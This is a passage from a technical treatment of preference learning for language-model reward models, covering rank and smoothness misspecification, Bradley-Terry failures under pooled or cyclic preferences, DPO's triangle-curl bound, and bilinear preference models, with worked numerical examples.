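Raising the rank $k$ reduces the error from omitted singular values but increases the error from estimating more parameters. In the earlier example, the weights of the 1,000 users have squared singular values of 500, 300, 150, 40 and 10. The 768 features are scaled here so that the squared error in the weights equals the squared error in the reward gap. The table adds the estimation error, $k(U+d-k)/n$, to the error from omitted singular values.

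| $k$ | 30,000 comparisons | 100,000 comparisons | 1 million comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.226 | 0.103 | 0.055 |
| 4 | 0.245 | 0.081 | 0.017 |
| 5 | 0.294 | 0.088 | 0.009 |

The true rank is 5, but a rank-5 model is the best choice only above roughly 176,000 comparisons. With fewer comparisons, estimating the fifth direction adds more error than including it removes.

Assuming the wrong smoothness usually slows learning without stopping it. Suppose the true reward has $d_0=2$ and $s=2$, but the learner keeps the number of waves that would be optimal for another order $s'$. If $s'=5$, it keeps only $n^{1/6}$ waves, and the squared error falls like $n^{-1/3}$. A squared error of 0.01 requires ten waves and therefore a million comparisons, a thousand times as many as with the correct order. If $s'=1$, the learner keeps $n^{1/2}$ waves, more than it can estimate well, and needs 10,000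 comparisons. The error falls to zero in both cases because the learner adds waves as $n$ grows. A learner that fixes a bound on the norm of order 5 may never get close to a rougher reward.

Missing features are worse because they cause error that more data can't remove. In the earlier example, the ideal length is 300 words and the linear model's fitted weight is zero. If lengths are spread evenly from 100 to 500 words, the squared error stays at 2.84.

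For a system that learns while it chooses responses, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, bound the resulting regret under the usual penalty for departing from the reference policy. Let $\zeta$ be the largest error, over all prompts and responses, of the best reward in the class. Their bound is the usual one for a correct class, based on the eluder dimension and the size of the class, plus a term of order

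$$\eta\,T\zeta^2 .$$

The bound on the loss scales with the square of the error $\zeta$, as it does for greedy sampling. If the learner knew the best reward in the class, its policy would lose at most $\eta\zeta^2/2$ per round, which is 0.005 for $\eta=1$ and $\zeta=0.1$. Without the penalty, picking the response with the highest estimated reward could lose up to $2\zeta$, or 0.2.

This result has limits for preference learning. The learner observes numerical rewards, not comparisons, and it adds $\zeta$ to its exploration bonus, so it has to know $\zeta$ or use an outer procedure that tries several guesses. Because $\zeta$ is a worst-case error, one badly fitted entry in a low-rank table can make the bound useless even if the average error is tiny.

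### Choosing the rank and the smoothness

A developer can choose $k$ and $s$ by testing several values on held-out comparisons, as with the penalty $\tau$ in kernel logistic regression. For kernel methods, tuning $\tau$ alone largely corrects for a wrong $s$. The earlier shrinkage formula implies that a kernel of order 5 still reaches the rate for $s=2$ with the right $\tau$. A kernel that is too rough can also reach the rate for the true order, as long as that order is at most twice the kernel's.

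The held-out set has to be fairly large. Suppose one model has the correct reward gaps and another is off by 0.1 on every pair. For evenly matched pairs, the expected log-likelihood per comparison differs by only about 0.00125, while the difference on a single comparison has a standard deviation of about 0.05. It takes about 6,400 held-out comparisons for the expected difference to be twice its standard error.

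A developer should split the data to match how the system will be used. Leaving out some comparisons from every user tests the model only on users it was trained on. To choose $k$ for new users, the developer must leave out whole users, then fit their weights on some of their comparisons and test on the rest. Similarly, a test on responses that also appear in the training data is a poor measure of how well a smooth reward extends to new responses.

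Even a large, well-chosen test set selects the best rank for the available data, which may differ from the true rank. In the example above, the best rank with 100,000 comparisons was 4, although the true rank was 5. The test set also can't reveal features that none of the sampled users care about, or errors on responses that nobody compared. If every class fits equally badly, only repeated judgments of the same pairs can distinguish a wrong class from noisy choices.

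Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that fitting a Bradley-Terry model to unlimited data minimizes the average Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the true and fitted choice probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it appears. If the class contains the truth, the weights don't affect the fitted probabilities for the pairs that appear, but otherwise collecting different pairs changes the fitted reward. Held-out comparisons from the same source have the same weights, so testing on them doesn't reveal this dependence.

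A good fit can also come from how someone built the dataset. Suppose a developer draws every winning response from a strong model and, independently, every losing response from a weak one. Pukdee and colleagues show that these data follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with reward

$$r(x,y)=\log\frac{p_+(y\mid x)}{p_-(y\mid x)},$$

where $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the two models' probabilities. The reward then measures how much more likely the strong model is to write a response. An excellent held-out score would be no evidence that people's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, since nobody's judgment entered the data.

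### When pooled choices fit no reward

A single reward can fail to describe a group of people even if each person has one. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that a mixture of Bradley-Terry users is in general not a Bradley-Terry model, and gives an example with two equally common types of user and three responses.

| Response | Reward for type A | Reward for type B | Average |
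|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

With unlimited pooled data, an unrestricted reward ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the chance of beating a random response from the dataset. Suppose response 2 beats response 1 in 50.2 percent of choices, and response 3 loses to response 1 in 57 percent and to response 2 in 52 percent. Adding copies of response 3 to the dataset then raises response 1's Borda count relative to response 2's. When response 3 makes up 2 percent of the responses and the other two are equally common, the fitted reward ranks response 2 first. At 4 percent it ranks response 1 first, even though no one's preferences have changed.

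Pooling can also produce cycles. Suppose there are three equally large groups. The first gives responses A, B and C rewards of 6, 3 and 0, the second gives these rewards to B, C and A, and the third to C, A and B. In the pooled data, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with 64 percent of choices. The best single reward gives all three responses the same value, so it predicts 50 percent for each pair.

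A low-rank class solves this problem if the data record who made each choice. After subtracting each group's average reward, the three groups' rewards are $(3,0,-3)$, $(-3,3,0)$ and $(0,-3,3)$. These vectors sum to zero, so the table has rank 2, and the model predicts every group's choices exactly. It still doesn't determine which response to give when the user is unknown. It also cannot represent a cycle in one person's choices, because each row of the table is a reward, which always ranks the responses.

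### Measuring the part that is not a reward

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. It treats $\frac1\eta\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ as the reward and maximizes the Bradley-Terry likelihood, so it also assumes that preferences come from a reward. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) measure how much worse DPO performs when this assumption is false in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*.

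Let $f^*(y,y')$ be the true log-odds that people choose $y$ over $y'$, leaving out the prompt. If the log-odds are differences between rewards, they cancel around any triangle of responses. The triangle-curl is the average squared amount by which they fail to cancel:

$$\mathcal I=\mathbb E\Big[\big(f^*(y_1,y_2)+f^*(y_2,y_3)+f^*(y_3,y_1)\big)^2\Big].$$

It is zero exactly when preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. Cycles make it positive, but so can preferences with a clear ranking. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 60 percent of the time. The ranking is clear, but given the first two rates, the Bradley-Terry model requires A to beat C 69 percent of the time.

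The reward closest to $f^*$ gives each response its average log-odds against a random other response. Subtracting this reward's differences from $f^*$ leaves a part whose average square is $\mathcal I/3$. In the best case, with an unrestricted reward, Wills and colleagues bound the excess loss, meaning the average log-likelihood that any reward must give up compared with the true choice probabilities:

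$$\frac{\delta^2}{6}\,\mathcal I \;\le\; \text{excess loss} \;\le\; \frac{1}{24}\,\mathcal I .$$

The lower bound assumes that all true and fitted probabilities lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. The logistic curve has slope at least $\delta(1-\delta)$ over this range, so the argument can be tightened by replacing $\delta^2$ with $\delta(1-\delta)$.

When three equally common responses form a cycle in which each beats the next with probability 2/3, $\mathcal I$ is 0.96 and the true excess loss is 0.038, just under the upper bound of 0.040. The printed lower bound is 0.018 and the tighter version is 0.036, so the triangle-curl nearly determines the excess loss in this case.

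For ReLU networks, the paper adds an approximation term that shrinks as the network grows, assuming the closest reward is Hölder smooth of order at most 1. The triangle-curl term does not shrink, so a larger network cannot remove the error that arises when no reward represents the preferences. A finite-sample bound adds an estimation error based on Rademacher complexity without localization, so it has the same slow $\sqrt{\text{complexity}/n}$ form as Luo and colleagues' bound. The finite-sample bound also does not specify how large the network should be for a given $n$.

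The bounds also apply to how often DPO increases the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the other's, relative to the reference policy. This measure is limited because DPO can increase the ratio while making both responses less likely. Wills and colleagues leave estimating the triangle-curl from data as an open problem. A direct estimate would need repeated judgments of all three pairs in many triangles, and developers don't usually collect comparisons that way.

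*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) studies the case where preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model but the policy class is too small to represent the true reward. Close to the starting policy, the rewards that DPO can represent are approximately linear in fixed features, which are the gradients of the policy's log-probabilities. DPO then has the same problem as a linear model fitted to a nonlinear reward. A richer policy class can remove this error, unlike the error from triangle-curl.

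### Richer embeddings and consistent rankings

A reward that depends only on an embedding gives the same value to any responses that the embedding merges. A richer embedding separates more responses, but it also exposes more comparisons that a single reward may be unable to reconcile. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, split the excess loss exactly into two parts:

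- The embedding loss is the information about people's choices that the embedding discards.
- The agreement cost is the distance between the reward's predictions and the average choice probabilities that remain visible through the embedding.

They illustrate this with the same two-to-one cycle, giving the three responses the features $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$. An embedding that keeps only the first coordinate merges the first and third responses. The second response loses to one of them and beats the other, so it appears to win half the time, which hides the cycle. An embedding that keeps both coordinates separates all three responses and reveals the cycle.

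The total loss is still 0.038, however. All of it is embedding loss with one coordinate and agreement cost with two. More generally, if a richer embedding contains all the information in a simpler one, any reward built on the simpler embedding can also be built on the richer one. With unlimited data, exact training and no limit on the reward, a richer embedding therefore cannot increase the smallest possible excess loss.

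Dong and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the largest embedding can be suboptimal. Their lower bound restricts each reward gap to a range that depends on the embedding, which can make a richer embedding worse. In their experiments on simulated users, joke ratings, sushi rankings and conversations with language models, embedding loss fell and agreement cost rose as the dimension grew, and their total was often lowest at an intermediate dimension. Cycles alone cannot explain that minimum when the embeddings are nested, so it probably reflects finite data or imperfect fitting. The minimum is still a practical reason to test several dimensions, but it resembles the usual trade-off between approximation and estimation error.

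Smoothness limits the error an embedding introduces by merging similar responses. If every user's reward changes by at most $L\rho^\alpha$ between responses at distance $\rho$, merging responses up to $\rho$ apart adds at most $L^2\rho^{2\alpha}/4$ to the average squared error in choice probabilities. With $L=\alpha=1$ and $\rho=0.1$, this bound is 0.0025.

The paper also argues that training the embedding and the reward together does not find the best balance, because the process can converge only when the reward is constant on the data. This follows from the paper's update rule, which multiplies each response's probability by $e^{\beta r}$ in every round, for some $\beta>0$. The usual objective keeps the policy near a fixed reference, so the argument as stated does not apply to it.

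### Low rank in the preference relation

Another option is to drop the reward and model the choice between two responses directly. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, use known features and assume that

$$P(y\text{ preferred to }y'\mid x)=\sigma\big(\phi(x,y)^\top\Theta\,\phi(x,y')\big),\qquad \Theta^\top=-\Theta,$$

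where $\Theta$ has rank at most $2r$. The condition $\Theta^\top=-\Theta$ ensures that the two responses' chances of winning add up to one. In a low-rank reward class, the matrix relates users to responses. Here it relates responses to each other, and all users share it.

A low-rank matrix in this model can produce a cycle of preferences instead of a consistent ranking. If one feature is constant, a linear reward corresponds to a matrix of rank 2. But if the features place three responses evenly around a circle, another rank-2 matrix makes the first beat the second, the second beat the third, and the third beat the first. With 768 features, a rank-2 matrix has 1,533 free parameters and a rank-10 matrix has 7,625. On the scale of the first table, these matrices need about 153,000 and 763,000 comparisons, compared with 76,800 for a linear reward. An unrestricted matrix would need about 29 million.

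When preferences form a cycle, there may be no best response, so the learner looks for a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. For a symmetric cycle of three responses, it chooses each a third of the time. Lee, Hong and colleagues add a penalty to this game and show that a policy's shortfall is at most on the order of the squared error in $\Theta$. Earlier results of this kind relied on the KL penalty, but theirs holds for any strongly convex penalty.

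They then prove two regret bounds, assuming an exploration policy whose responses cover all $d$ feature directions. Let $C$ be the smallest eigenvalue of the feature covariance under that policy. A greedy method that does not use the low-rank structure has regret of order $\eta\,d^4C^{-1}(\log T)^2$. The other method explores first, fits $\Theta$ with a nuclear-norm penalty and then keeps the resulting policy. Its regret is of order $C^{-2}\sqrt{\eta rT}$, up to logarithmic factors.

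The second bound contains a factor of $C^{-2}$, which is at least $d^2$ because feature vectors of length at most 1 limit $C$ to at most $1/d$. The paper nevertheless describes the bound as free of polynomial factors in $d$. The theorem also requires $T$ to exceed order $C^{-4}dr$, which is more than $10^{14}$ rounds with 768 features. The theorem shows how regret scales with rank and the number of rounds, but it gives no useful guarantee for language-model embeddings.

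*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) introduced a version in which a language model learns the response vectors, and reported that it captured cyclic preferences. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that with two-dimensional vectors, the model cannot represent three responses in a cycle and a fourth that beats them all. One response beats another if it lies less than half a turn ahead of it in a fixed direction, so all the responses that a given response beats lie within the same half-circle. There the relation ranks them by angle, which allows no cycle. With more dimensions the model can represent this case, but for any fixed number of dimensions there are cycles for which it fails.

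Huang and colleagues add an ordinary reward difference to the bilinear term:

$$r(y)-r(y')+v_y^\top \Omega\, v_{y'},\qquad \Omega^\top=-\Omega.$$

A response with a high reward can then rank above every response in a cycle. The sum is a bilinear form with two extra coordinates, so the main change is that the model always includes a ranking term. The split into a reward and a cyclic part matches the one underlying the triangle-curl if the vectors $v_y$ average to zero. The model gives every vector length 1, which does not guarantee a zero average.

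On *RewardBench 2*, the hybrid model improved on both the Bradley-Terry and the purely bilinear model, by 1.23 percent with the small language model Gemma-2B-it. It did particularly well on ties. An ordinary reward can represent ties by giving responses equal values, so this gain is not evidence of cycles, though Huang and colleagues take it as evidence that the model handles complex preferences. Stronger evidence would come from asking the same people to judge all three pairs in many sets of three responses, and testing whether the cyclic part of the model predicts choices that the best reward gets wrong.
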